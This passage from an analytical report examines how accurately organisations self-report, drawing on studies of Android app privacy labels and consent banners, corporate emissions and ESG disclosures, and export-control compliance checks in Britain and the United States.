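Developers can pay for an independent security review and advertise it on the label. In September 2023, 9 of the 27 apps with such a review had discrepancies, a much lower rate than among apps in general. Developers who pay for a review may be more careful anyway, so the lower rate does not show that the reviews improved the labels. Google also warns that the review may not cover the label's accuracy.

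### When the label and the privacy policy disagree

Running thousands of apps is laborious, so some researchers compare the label with the app's privacy policy instead. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) did this for 6,051 Android apps, using listings collected in August and September 2025. The researchers used a language model to work out from each policy which of Google's 14 data categories the developer collected and shared. On 100 policies also labelled by hand by a researcher, the model found 92% of the sharing disclosures, and about 90% of those it reported were correct.

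Apps' privacy policies and labels disagreed on 33% of entries for collection and 31% for sharing, where an entry is one data category for one app. More than 90% of apps had at least one category that appeared in the policy but not on the label. Most sharing entries are blank in both documents, so they would often match by chance. Khatun and colleagues correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.31 for collection and 0.16 for sharing.

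In most disagreements, the policy disclosed more than the label. For sharing, the policy included a category missing from the label in 26% of entries, and the reverse happened in 5%. This pattern would appear if developers left unwelcome facts off the label, which users see first, but also if lawyers wrote policies broadly to protect the company. The researchers also widened the gap by assuming that a developer shared every category it collected when its policy mentioned sharing only in general terms.

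Khatun and colleagues compared developers' privacy labels with their privacy policies and never ran the apps. A label could match the policy while both were false, or omit something from the policy and still be accurate. Their 33% therefore measures inconsistency, and it cannot confirm or contradict the 81% that Arkalakis and colleagues found by observing how apps behaved.

Google raised a similar objection in 2023, after the Mozilla Foundation compared the labels and privacy policies of 40 popular apps by hand. Google called Mozilla's grades arbitrary and its method flawed. According to WIRED's *You Can't Trust App Developers' Privacy Claims on Google Play*, Google argued that the researchers had misunderstood which products the policies covered, or had read the wrong policies. Mozilla replied that it had used the policies that developers had linked to on Google Play, and asked whether users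 were supposed to trust the label or the policy.

A large company may write one policy for its website and a dozen apps, so a shorter label for one app isn't necessarily wrong. But users can't tell which parts of such a policy apply to the app, so the policy is little help in checking the label. Google's objection also applies to the newer study of 6,051 apps, but not to the study by Arkalakis and colleagues, which took its evidence from the apps' behaviour.

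The exemption for service providers makes sharing particularly hard to check. A developer that sends usage data to an analytics company may leave the transfer off the label if the company processes the data only on the developer's behalf, but must declare it if the company combines data from many customers to build advertising profiles. The developer decides which description fits, and neither users nor outside researchers can tell from the app's traffic. Khatun and colleagues give the example of the video app MX Player, whose privacy policy describes links to Google Analytics, Facebook's advertising service and other partners. A developer who classes all such partners as service providers can still display "No data shared with third parties".

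Some errors look more like confusion than concealment. Khatun and colleagues also collected 3,111 apps without a privacy policy, and the developers of 24% of them had declared that the app shared data but collected none. This makes little sense under Google's definitions and doesn't make the app look better. Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, examined the labels of 1.1 million apps and found that developers declared too much as well as too little. Developers told them that Google's guidance was unclear and changed often. A simple automatic check could reject a form that declares sharing without collection, just as the Department of Commerce could have returned the Safe Harbor forms that left questions unanswered.

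### Whether consent banners do what they say

A consent banner is also a declaration, since the developer implies that the app will wait for an answer and respect it. Under EU law, a company that relies on consent must obtain it before processing the data. Researchers can test whether an app waits for the answer and respects it by recording the app's traffic before anyone touches the banner and again after someone presses "reject".

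Arkalakis and colleagues included such a test. They report that 78.6% of the apps that asked for consent disregarded the user's choice, but this figure combines two kinds of behaviour. In about 61% of these apps, their software found no reject button and the app accessed or sent undeclared data anyway. In another 17% or so, the software pressed "reject" and the app still accessed or sent undeclared data, though about half of these apps then shut the user out. Only this 17% clearly overrode a refusal. The software may also have missed some reject buttons, such as those marked only with an X.

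The 17% could also be too low because the researchers counted only data missing from the label. They would not have counted an app that declared location tracking and continued it after the user refused consent. Most apps showed no consent banner, and about 79% of those accessed or sent undeclared data.

In 2026, researchers reported the same problem in apps that use the Transparency and Consent Framework, the advertising industry's shared system for recording users' choices. They found that 66.2% of the apps they analysed shared, without consent, the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise the device. When the researchers interacted with the apps, 55.3% sent the identifier before the user had responded to the consent banner. Adopting a standard banner evidently did not ensure that apps waited for the user's choice before sharing the identifier.

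Banners can also make the label less informative. Google lets a developer omit a transfer from the label if the app tells the user about it prominently and obtains consent. Among apps whose banner the software accepted, about 86% then accessed or sent data that was not on the label. Arkalakis and colleagues acknowledge that Google's rules allow this. A user who compares labels before choosing an app would not see these practices and would learn of them only from a pop-up after installing it, when many people just want to start using the app.

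### Accountability under the GDPR

European law requires much more than a privacy label or a consent banner. The records the GDPR requires must cover why a company uses personal data, whose data it holds, who receives it and whether it goes abroad. High-risk processing also requires an impact assessment, which must describe the planned use, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them.

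Companies do not have to publish their records or impact assessments. Researchers therefore have no public list to sample, and there is no misstatement rate for these documents like those for Safe Harbor or app labels. Regulators see some of them, but often only after a complaint or data breach, so the ones they see are not a random sample.

Outside tests still give some idea of how reliable the records are likely to be. A company must know what data its software collects and who receives it to record either correctly. If most label discrepancies occur because developers do not understand third-party libraries, those developers will probably also leave the libraries' data transfers out of their GDPR records. Similarly, a company may have a log of a user's consent even though its app sent the data before the user consented.

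Developers also overlook data that their own code records. CyberInsider's *67% of Android apps log data not mentioned in their privacy policies* reports a study of nearly 87 million entries from apps' internal logs, collected between November 2024 and September 2025. Developers use these logs to find faults and monitor performance, but they can contain locations, device identifiers and even passwords. Of the apps studied, 88% had a privacy policy, but only 28.5% mentioned logging in it. Some of this data may never leave the phone, so the 67% figure does not measure improper sharing. But a developer who forgets that the logs exist is unlikely to include them in a record of processing or an impact assessment.

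## Reporting one's own emissions and ESG conduct

Most companies calculate their greenhouse gas emissions instead of measuring them, and the rules let them choose several inputs. An outsider therefore can't test an emissions report as directly as a researcher with a phone can test an app's privacy label. Researchers have had to estimate companies' emissions independently or look at what companies later did with their own numbers.

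### How a company arrives at its figure

A company first decides which operations' emissions it will count. It then collects activity data, such as litres of diesel burned or megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity bought, and multiplies each quantity by an emission factor, the amount of greenhouse gas that one unit of the activity typically releases. The company expresses emissions of methane and other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect, then adds up the emissions from all activities.

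Most large companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a private accounting standard that sorts emissions into three "scopes". Tonello's *Emission Impossible* gives the usual definitions. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from things the company owns or controls, such as boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, from suppliers' factories to the disposal of its products. Scope 3 is the largest of the three for many companies.

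A hypothetical drinks company burns gas in its factory, buys electricity and materials, and owns 40% of a second plant that a partner runs. The table shows its emissions in tonnes under two sets of reporting choices.

| Source | Higher figure | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gas in its own factory (scope 1): 10,000 MWh at 0.2 tonnes each | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Partner-run plant emitting 5,000 tonnes (scope 1) | 2,000, counting its 40% share | 0, counting only plants it runs |
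| Electricity (scope 2): 20,000 MWh at 0.4 tonnes each | 8,000, using the grid average | 2,000, after buying renewable certificates for 15,000 MWh |
| Materials costing $50 million (scope 3) | 20,000, at 0.4 kg per dollar | 12,500, at 0.25 kg per dollar |
| Total | 32,000 | 16,500 |

The higher total is almost twice the lower one, and for scopes 1 and 2 alone it is three times as high (12,000 tonnes against 4,000), although the company burned the same gas and used the same electricity in both cases. If it also reported its investments under scope 3, its 2,000 tonnes from the partner's plant would reappear there, but many companies report only some parts of scope 3. The example is not extreme, since *The trillion-dollar question behind corporate net-zero pledges* (2026), from IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, puts the effect of accounting flexibility alone at roughly a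 factor of two.

Certificates make a large difference to reported emissions. Tonello reports that median scope 2 emissions among companies in the S&P 500, an index of large listed US companies, fell by about 39% between 2021 and 2025 when calculated from the local grid's average emissions rate, and by about 59% when calculated from the companies' electricity contracts and certificates. NVIDIA and T-Mobile reported zero on the contract basis in 2025 despite substantial emissions on the grid basis. Companies normally publish both numbers, but a reader who sees only the zero will be misled.

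The choice of emission factor can cause large unintentional errors. Many companies estimate their suppliers' emissions with a model that assumes all their purchases come from one region, even if the goods come from places with dirtier power stations. Watershed's *Rectifying major discrepancies in corporate emissions measurements* describes a study in which such models missed about two billion tonnes of emissions across the supply chains of more than 400 companies. Watershed sells emissions software and helped write the study, so it has an interest in the finding.

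Reported totals also rise when companies report more of what they emit. *Better reporting drives sharp rise in companies' emissions* (Wright, 2026) describes research at the University of Cologne on 600 listed European companies. Their reported emissions rose by more than 500% between 2014 and 2023, mostly because they disclosed more. A company that starts counting its suppliers' emissions will appear to emit more than a competitor that doesn't, so companies have little incentive to start.

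Companies have so much discretion over scope 2 and scope 3 figures that it is often hard to call one false. Scope 1 is a fairer test of accuracy because it covers gases released from the company's own sites, where others might detect them.

### Comparing reports with satellite-based estimates

*Emissions dissonance* (Lepere, Maso and colleagues, 2025) compared companies' reported scope 1 emissions for 2022 with independent estimates. The reported figures came from Refinitiv Eikon, a commercial database of company disclosures. The estimates came from Climate TRACE, a non-profit coalition that uses data from more than 300 satellites and thousands of sensors to estimate emissions from individual sites. The researchers added up each company's share of its sites' emissions, then kept only the 279 companies whose names matched exactly in both databases. They allowed a 20% tolerance for errors in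 both sets of figures.

| Reported emissions compared with the estimate | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20% | 29 | 10% |
| At least 20% higher | 175 | 63% |
| At least 20% lower | 75 | 27% |

The median gap for the 75 under-reporting companies was 248% of the reported figure, so a typical company that reported one million tonnes would have emitted about 3.5 million. Together, the 75 companies reported 0.14 billion tonnes, compared with an estimated 0.47 billion.

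The 175 companies that reported more than Climate TRACE estimated probably did not exaggerate their emissions, because Climate TRACE does not cover every site a large company has and its totals are often too low. The missing sites could also hide under-reporting. A company that left out half its emissions would seem accurate if Climate TRACE had missed half its sites, so the sample could contain more than 75 under-reporters. But an estimate that matches only one company's report in ten is imprecise, and some of the 75 may not have under-reported.

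Lepere and colleagues call the Climate TRACE figures "observed" emissions, but they are partly modelled. Climate TRACE uses engineering models to estimate how much gas each oil and gas site burns, vents and leaks, and it publishes no margin of error for the results. This matters because most of the under-reporters were energy companies. By the study's counts, 47 of the 79 energy companies under-reported (59%), compared with 28 of the other 200 companies (14%). The sample included about 39 American energy companies, and 33 of them under-reported. This could mean that nearly all American energy companies under-report, or that the models overestimate emissions from American oil and gas fields.

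Other measurements make widespread under-reporting more plausible. A 2024 study by Sherwin and colleagues, cited by Lepere and colleagues, combined about a million aerial site measurements from six US regions. It estimated that oil and gas operations there lost about three times as much methane as the government's inventory implied. The study supports the direction of the finding, but it can't show which companies misreported.

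An oil company can also underreport its emissions unintentionally. If it estimates leakage by multiplying its gas production by a standard factor, a badly leaking well adds no more to the reported total than a sound well with the same output. This is an accepted method, so the company can follow it correctly and not discover the error unless it looks for leaks.

The researchers also checked for errors in the database by having three assistants compare its entries for all 75 companies with the companies' own publications. They found three discrepancies, all too small to change the result. It is harder to rule out that the researchers and the companies counted different emissions. The researchers assigned each company a share of each site's emissions proportional to its stake, but many companies count all the emissions from sites they run and none from sites their partners run. A company with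 minority stakes in many oil fields could therefore appear among the 75 even though its report was correct.

Thirty-five of the 75 said their sustainability reporting was audited, so an audit evidently doesn't guarantee agreement with the independent estimate. Audits were more common in the full sample, at 63%, but the researchers found no significant link between auditing and under-reporting after accounting for sector, country and size.

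A gap between two figures doesn't show intent, so Lepere and colleagues looked at what the 33 American energy companies stood to gain or lose. Twelve tied executives' pay to emissions targets, but these targets accounted for only about 3% of target pay on average. Twenty-eight had headquarters in states with no emissions rules beyond the federal ones. The EPA had estimated that more accurate reporting would take an onshore producer an extra 90 hours, which is little for a company of this size. These companies seem to have had little to gain from lying or to fear from being wrong, which fits neglect at least as well as fraud. In King's College London's *Oil and gas companies found to underreport greenhouse gas emissions* (2025), Lepere leaves open whether the under-reporting was deliberate.

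He also points out that one company's error affects its customers' reports. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol treats a supplier's own emission factor as more accurate than an industry average. A power company that buys gas from an under-reporting producer and uses the producer's factor will therefore understate its scope 3 emissions. Its customers may then understate their scope 2 emissions, even though they have all followed the standard's advice.

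The 27% rate applies only to these 279 companies. Climate TRACE identifies owners or operators in just 14 of about 80 subsectors, and matching by name favours companies whose sites carry the corporate brand, as many oil companies' sites do. Lepere and colleagues calculate that global emissions could be 9.48 billion tonnes higher than thought if the whole energy sector under-reported on the same scale. They call this a thought experiment, and the sample is too unrepresentative for the figure to be used as an estimate.

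### When companies correct themselves

A company's corrections to its own emissions figures are evidence of error that doesn't depend on satellite measurements. If a company reports 100,000 tonnes for 2019 and two years later changes that figure to 112,000, it has conceded that the original was wrong, or at least that it now prefers another. *Widespread Revisions of Self-Reported Emissions by Major U.S. Corporations* (Cohen, Rouen and Sachdeva, 2025) looked for such changes in companies' reports. It covered 724 companies that were in the S&P 500 between 2010 and 2024 and found that companies had later altered 58% of their estimates, according to *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions* (Harvey, 2025).

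The rate at which companies revised their reported emissions stayed about the same for a decade. Companies were more likely to have understated their emissions than overstated them, and the understated tonnes were more than twice the overstated ones. Neither outside assurance nor changes in measurement method explained which figures companies revised. Commercial data providers did not appear to pass the corrections on, so investors who rely on them may still be using the original numbers.

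Counting companies instead of estimates gives a higher rate. Rouen and Cohen, in *California and other states move to regulate emissions disclosure*, report that 74% of S&P 500 companies revised their emissions data at least once between 2010 and 2020. In an earlier draft covering 276 companies, Cohen and Rouen (2025) put understatement over a decade at 265 million tonnes, before subtracting overstatements. OneStop ESG's *Harvard Study Finds 74% of S&P 500 Companies Revised Their Emissions* gives 135 million tonnes, which may be the total after subtracting them.

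The direction of the revisions is more informative than their number, since careless mistakes should go both ways. If 100 independent corrections were equally likely to go up or down, the chance that 70 or more would go up would be about 1 in 25,000. Companies' incentives could explain why more revisions go up than down. Investors and journalists may read the report in which a company announces this year's emissions, but few people notice when the company changes that number in a later report. Rouen told OneStop ESG that revisions often happen silently, and warned that a company could under-report to meet a target and correct the record years later.

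Honest errors can be one-sided too. Someone compiling a company's first emissions inventory is more likely to forget a warehouse than to count one twice, so later corrections will mostly add emissions. A company that buys a competitor may also add the competitor's past emissions to its own earlier figures. Cohen and Rouen conclude only that at least some of the misstatements are not errors. That seems about right, though their data can't show which ones.

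Revising a past year's emissions upward can even help a company. Suppose it reported 100 tonnes last year and reports 98 this year, a 2% cut. If it now raises last year's figure to 110, the cut becomes 11%. The correction may be entirely justified, but the larger cut gives the company less reason to resist it.

Some US energy utilities understated their progress when they reported emissions reductions to a voluntary government programme, according to a study by Tom Lyon described in University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*. Lyon attributes this to differing pressures from their stakeholders. If he is right, readers need to know what a company gains from a high or low number before they guess the direction of its errors.

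The 58% counts only errors that companies found and chose to publish, so it isn't comparable to the misstatement rate from the satellite comparison. A company that never rechecks its work would have a perfect record. *Emissions Restatements after the SEC's Request for Public Input on Climate-Related Disclosures* (Aobdia, Köchling and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition. It counts only revisions of at least 5% to the scope 1 figures that US companies had submitted to CDP, a non-profit that collects climate data by questionnaire. By this definition, companies restated their emissions in just 5.2% of company-years between 2011 and 2023.

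Restatements became more common after March 2021, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, asked for public comments on climate disclosure, a sign that mandatory rules might follow. Listed companies restated their emissions in 2.6% of company-years before the request and 12.2% afterwards. Compared with large private companies, which the SEC does not oversee, listed companies became 6.1 percentage points more likely to restate. The median upward revision was about 22% and the median downward revision about 12%.

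The errors in listed companies' old figures had probably been there for years, and companies looked for them once they expected a regulator to do the same. The low restatement rate before 2021 was therefore not evidence of accuracy. Aobdia and colleagues see signs of both weak record-keeping and strategic under-reporting. Companies that revised their figures upward later invested more in cutting emissions, so managers may have learned from the corrections. Unlike Cohen and his co-authors, Aobdia and colleagues found that companies with assured data made fewer upward revisions.

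Public attention doesn't always improve accuracy. *After Climate Scandals, Some Companies Don't Fix Emissions—They Fix the Numbers*, from the Foster School of Business, describes University of Washington research suggesting that some companies respond to a scandal by lowering their reported emissions without cutting their actual emissions by as much. A company criticized for its pollution has more to gain from reporting low emissions than one that receives no attention.

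All of these studies also leave out companies that publish nothing. By Lepere and colleagues' count, only about 20% of listed companies in the EU, Britain and the United States report scope 1 and 2 emissions. *Corporate Omissions* (2026) suggests that high emitters may withhold their figures to avoid scrutiny. If they do, the companies studied emit less than average and are perhaps more careful too.

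### Targets that disappear

A company can also stop reporting a number that makes it look bad. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had reported to CDP an emissions target ending in 2020. It included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered over 80% of the company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions, which excluded minor pledges. By the companies' own accounts, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (9%) failed. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on the target before its outcome was due.

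The accuracy problem is in what companies tell people after setting a target, since missing it doesn't make the original announcement false. Among the 721 companies with reported outcomes, 633 (88%) met their targets, but that figure excludes the 320 "disappeared" companies. Jiang and colleagues calculated from disclosed emissions that about 63% of the disappeared companies with absolute targets, meaning targets for total emissions, would have missed them. If the same share applied to all 320, about 290 of the 1,041 companies would have failed, or 28% instead of 9%.

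Jiang and colleagues found that some companies had a better reason for dropping their 2020 target, having replaced it with a more ambitious later one. Companies whose targets disappeared had been more likely to fall behind in earlier years, but on average they cut emissions about as much as companies that met theirs. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, which both postponed its target and erased it.

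The count of disappearances is probably too low, because Jiang and colleagues excluded companies that had stopped reporting to CDP altogether and counted a company with several targets as disappeared only if none of those targets was classed as achieved or failed. They had to rely on companies' own reports of success, though they confirmed that companies reporting success had cut their emissions more than those reporting failure. Companies that set targets and report to CDP tend to have better environmental records than other CDP reporters, so the results may make companies in general look better than they are.

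The failures drew little attention. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of these reports acknowledged the failure. Journalists covered three failures (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear), all of which the companies had admitted. They covered 48 of the successes and none of the targets that disappeared. Companies that missed their targets saw no significant drop in share price, media sentiment or environmental ratings compared with companies that met theirs. But media sentiment and ratings had improved when companies first announced the targets.

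Investors and journalists mostly didn't react when a target disappeared, contrary to the economists' argument that readers will treat silence as bad news. An investor who assumed that the company had missed the target would have been right more often than not. A company could therefore take credit for announcing a target and later drop it with almost no consequences. Admitting failure may even have been riskier. Kraft Heinz and FedEx were open about their failures, and their shares fell by about 6% and 4% relative to what the market would predict around the time of the articles about them. Two companies are too few to prove anything, however.

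*Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* (Salvador, 2026) reports that 83% of the companies with an emissions target in a Harvard database covering 2000 to 2024 revised it before the target year. A revision can make a target stricter or looser, or just change its baseline, so this figure shows how hard targets are to track, not how many companies backed out. The next large group of deadlines falls in 2030. According to Tonello, 58% of S&P 500 companies with scope 1 targets reported flat or rising scope 1 emissions between 2021 and 2025, so many of them will soon have to decide whether to admit failure.

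### Claims beyond climate

The social and governance parts of ESG reports are harder to test because satellites can't detect underpaid workers or conflicts of interest. Restatements are one of the few available measures of their accuracy. *Restatement of CSR Reports* found that the median restated item in companies' corporate social responsibility reports changed by about 10%, and that the errors tended toward overstatement.

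Restatements were more common among companies that reported strong social performance, had environmental targets or paid for an audit. These companies may check their work more carefully and so find more mistakes, as listed companies apparently did after the SEC's request, so their higher rate of restatements doesn't show that they are less honest. Researchers can avoid this problem when a government keeps its own record of the facts, as with the EPA penalties that Romi studied, but few ESG claims can be checked against such a record.

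### Disclosure rules in the EU and the United States

The EU and the US federal government are retreating from making these reports compulsory, while California is going ahead. The EU's reporting directive originally covered about 50,000 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review, but cuts in March 2026 limited it to the largest. In the United States, the SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024 that never took effect. 3BL Media's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Climate Disclosure Rules* reported in June 2026 that the agency had proposed rescinding it. The proposal was still undecided at the end of July, when Ranganathan (2026) argued for keeping the rule in *Rescinding US SEC's Disclosure Rule Will Blindfold Investors to Climate Risk*. California's law applies to companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue, nearly 2,600 in all. Their first emissions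 reports, covering scopes 1 and 2, are due by 10 November 2026, according to 3BL Media's *From Climate Reporting to Climate Readiness*, with scope 3 to follow in 2027. The law also requires outside assurance. The maximum penalty is $500,000 a year, at most 0.05% of a covered company's revenue, so fines alone will give companies little reason to look for their own mistakes.

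## Classifying one's own exports and vouching for the buyer

An exporter has to work out whether export rules cover its goods and vouch for what a foreign buyer will do with them. The buyer's future conduct is harder to know than the past conduct a company describes in its own emissions report. British inspectors grade exporters' paperwork every year, and American officials visit a small number of foreign buyers. Both publish failure rates, though neither rate comes from a random sample.

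### Four decisions before a shipment

The exporter starts with the control list. Britain's lists of dual-use goods come from international agreements on nuclear, missile, chemical, biological and conventional weapons, according to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). The entries are technical. US controls on AI chips, for instance, cover chips with a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance density (speed relative to chip size) is at least 5.92. Fox (2025), a US Department of Commerce agent, gives these figures in *Criminal Complaint*, a sworn statement in a chip-smuggling case.

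Precise entries help honest exporters, but manufacturers can also use them to design products that the list doesn't cover. After the United States restricted advanced chips in October 2022, Nvidia developed others specifically for China. An exporter could truthfully declare that these chips needed no licence until the government extended the controls to cover them a year later.

US exporters file their own description of every shipment that is worth at least $2,500 or needs a licence, and smugglers file false ones. In the scheme Fox alleges, smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on AI processors with those of "Sandkyan", apparently a fake company, and the export paperwork described the processors as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". An official who read only the filing would have had little reason to inspect the shipment.

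If the product is on the list, the exporter needs a licence. In 2025 British companies made 14,849 applications for standard individual licences. Applicants supply technical specifications, government experts check the classification, and officials consult the foreign and defence ministries before they decide. Under an open general licence, there is no such review before a shipment, and the registered company itself judges whether the shipment meets the licence's published terms. Companies registered for open general export licences 1,192 times in 2025, but one registration can cover many shipments.

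A company can easily make a mistake here by not reading the licence terms. The Export Control Joint Unit reminds exporters that their registration letter is not the licence, and tells them not to rely on the summary they saw when they registered. A less honest company might choose a classification that lets it use an open licence, to avoid the expert review that comes with an individual application.

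The exporter must also identify the buyer. It can check the buyer's name against government lists of restricted companies, but a smuggler can set up a front company with no history or use a straw purchaser, who buys on behalf of a hidden customer. A name check also may not reveal who owns the buyer. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Department of Commerce's export control agency, published a rule extending restrictions on listed companies to firms at least half owned by them. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) reports that the bureau later suspended the rule. Without such a rule, an exporter can check a buyer's name honestly and still supply a restricted company's subsidiary.

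Finally, the exporter has to find out what the goods are for, usually from an end-use statement in which the buyer names the final user and the purpose. A U.S. Department of Justice court filing describes one American version, Form 711, which exporters or their shippers submitted to the Department of Commerce. The exporter is passing on the buyer's promise, and even a sincere buyer may later resell the goods. A dishonest buyer can have them shipped to a country for which no licence is needed, then re-export them. Fox describes a Houston company that bought at least $60 million worth of Nvidia processors, some of which went through Singapore and Malaysia to China.

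The intended use can also bring unlisted goods under control. In Britain an exporter may need a licence for an ordinary product if it could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to military use in a country under an arms embargo. Officials used this power to stop 77 shipments in 2025. The duty to seek a licence depends partly on what the exporter suspects, so a company that asks its customers few questions will have fewer suspicions to act on.

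### What British inspectors find

The Export Control Joint Unit made 383 compliance checks in 2025, up from 270 in 2024. It inspects new licence holders, revisits established ones at intervals based on risk, and tries to return within six to eight months to companies that fail. Inspectors use four grades, with definitions agreed with the customs authority. The table gives the UK government's 2025 results, with the number of inspections in brackets.

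| Grade | Meaning | First inspections | Routine inspections | Revisits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | All documents fully in order | 33% (26) | 37% (82) | 63% (38) |
| Generally compliant | Minor errors, such as typing mistakes | 22% (17) | 27% (60) | 15% (9) |
| Not fully compliant | Repeated minor errors, a substantive error in one of several shipments, or the wrong licence quoted when the exporter held a suitable one | 21% (16) | 19% (42) | 13% (8) |
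| Non-compliant | Significant errors, such as goods or destinations the licence does not permit, or a missing permission or undertaking | 24% (19) | 18% (40) | 8% (5) |

Almost half of the first inspections (35 of 78) and more than a third of the routine ones (82 of 224) ended in one of the two lowest grades. Some of these companies had exported nothing they shouldn't have. A company that quotes the wrong licence while holding the right one has made a clerical error. Even a non-compliant company may have sent permitted goods to a respectable customer without first getting a signed undertaking. The government names five reasons for non-compliant grades in 2025:

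- no valid undertaking from the buyer
- a destination the licence did not permit
- goods the licence did not permit
- no valid approval from the Ministry of Defence
- no valid export licence at all.

It does not give the number of companies that failed for each reason. The 18% is therefore a rate of significant licensing errors, and the share of exporters whose goods reached people who should not have had them could be much lower.

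In 2025 the inspectors concentrated on priority sites, intelligence leads and companies they had not inspected for years, so their results probably overstate the failure rate among licence holders. The inspectors don't inspect companies that needed a licence and never applied for one. Customs officers stop some of those companies' exports at the border, and they seized strategic goods 172 times in 2025.

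Companies that had failed an earlier inspection did much better on the revisit than companies inspected routinely. From 2023 to 2025 combined, 11 of 140 revisits (8%) ended in the lowest grade, non-compliant, compared with 108 of 551 routine inspections (20%).

It seems likely that many of the failed companies corrected the faults the inspector had pointed out, since they did better than average the next time. Luck could explain some of the improvement, because a company whose one bad shipment happened to be inspected would probably do better next time without changing anything. But luck would only bring the failed companies back to the average.

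But a revisit is also an easier test. The company has a warning letter listing what to fix, and it normally knows the date of the visit. The revisit may cover only a few months of exports, so there are fewer shipments in which to find a mistake. Some companies will have given up the licence they were misusing, since inspectors recommend this when a licence doesn't cover a company's goods.

The revisit results are decent evidence that companies can correct their paperwork after an inspector shows them the errors. They are weak evidence about classification, because the inspectors are not qualified to rule on it, and no evidence that foreign buyers keep their promises. The government doesn't report whether the improvement lasts until the next routine inspection.

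### Visits to buyers abroad

Checking whether a buyer has kept its promise requires a visit. In an end-use check, a government official visits a foreign buyer to confirm that it exists and that the goods are in the declared place and being used as declared. The United States makes these checks both before it grants a licence and after the goods have arrived.

The State Department checks buyers of American weapons and other defence goods through a programme called Blue Lantern. In the 2025 fiscal year, officials closed more than 350 cases and rated 27% of them unfavourable, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The most common reason was that the foreign party refused to cooperate (55 cases). In 29 cases, the department had damaging information about the party or considered it unreliable. Officials could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods in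 20 cases, could not confirm that it existed in nine, and found insecure storage in five. These figures add up to more than the number of unfavourable cases, so some cases must have had more than one cause.

Some of these checks took place before the export, when the department could still refuse the licence, so an unfavourable rating doesn't necessarily mean that weapons went missing. Officials also use a watch list of about 295,000 names to target suspicious buyers, so the 27% should overstate the rate among all buyers.

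The programme's failure rate has fallen, from more than 40% of closed cases in fiscal 2019 to more than a third in 2024 and 27% in 2025. Buyers may have become more honest, or the department may have chosen different buyers to check. Regional rates change too sharply to be reliable. The share of unfavourable results in South and Central Asia rose from 17% to 50% in one year, but officials began only about 16 checks there in 2025, 4% of the total.

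The Bureau of Industry and Security does the same job for dual-use goods. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) covers 676 checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023 that related mainly to Russia or Belarus. Because the United States refuses licences for sensitive exports to both countries, the Bureau looked mostly for goods that might reach them through other countries. It rated 544 checks favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified.

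"Favourable" means the buyer was using the goods in line with the licence and the export rules. "Unfavourable" means the officer found signs of a breach, such as diversion to another user. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate, restricted access to its site or could not be found. In one unverified case, the shipment's final recipient was supposedly in Hong Kong, but it had no premises there and did not respond to the request for a visit.

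How often buyers broke the rules depends heavily on how one counts the 94 unverified buyers. If all of them were honest, 6% of the 676 checks involved a breach. If none were, the figure is 20%. An honest buyer might refuse a visit to protect its trade secrets, so the true figure is probably between the two. The State Department counts refusals and untraceable buyers as unfavourable, so 20% is the better figure to compare with its 27%.

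The Bureau's results are harder to interpret because of how it chose shipments to check. Specialists were supposed to pick high-risk shipments using the agency's written priorities, but most of those the auditors interviewed did not know about the priorities or did not use them. One specialist looked at shipments up to a year old, while another went back five years. Specialists also searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. The 676 checks are neither a random sample nor a reliable selection of the worst cases, so the true rate among Russia-related shipments could be higher or lower.

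Some ratings also rested on evidence that supervisors had not seen. Of 157 checks the auditors reviewed, 111 lacked supporting records in the Bureau's case system. Specialists later produced more documents for 79 of them but found nothing for seven, not even the officer's report of the visit. The Bureau also did not always act on suspicious results. It never put 15 of the 94 unverified parties on its watch list, and it took almost two years to add another.

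### How rarely anyone checks

The inspector general's second audit, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covers China and Hong Kong. In fiscal 2024 American companies sent 1,786,369 exports there, and the Bureau selected 174 for a check after delivery, or about one in 10,000. The total includes all kinds of goods, many of which presumably need no licence, so the rate for sensitive goods is probably higher.

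If these visits were the only way to catch a false declaration, p would be about one in 10,000, and deterring an exporter that stood to gain $100,000 would take a penalty of about $1 billion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* puts all the bureau's penalties in 2025 at $324 million, roughly a third of that. The real chance of being caught is higher, because officials aim their visits at risky shipments and also learn of violations from customs searches, informants, undercover agents and exporters' own disclosures.

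The Bureau approved only 642 checks for China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024, and the auditors found that officers had never carried out 23 of them. Staff had left another 76 open past the Bureau's deadlines, half of them for more than a year. Thirteen of these 76 had unsatisfactory results, but staff had not added the Chinese parties to the watch list, which would have prompted closer scrutiny of later licence applications. The Bureau's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The case system sends no reminders, so supervisors had to look up each check individually.

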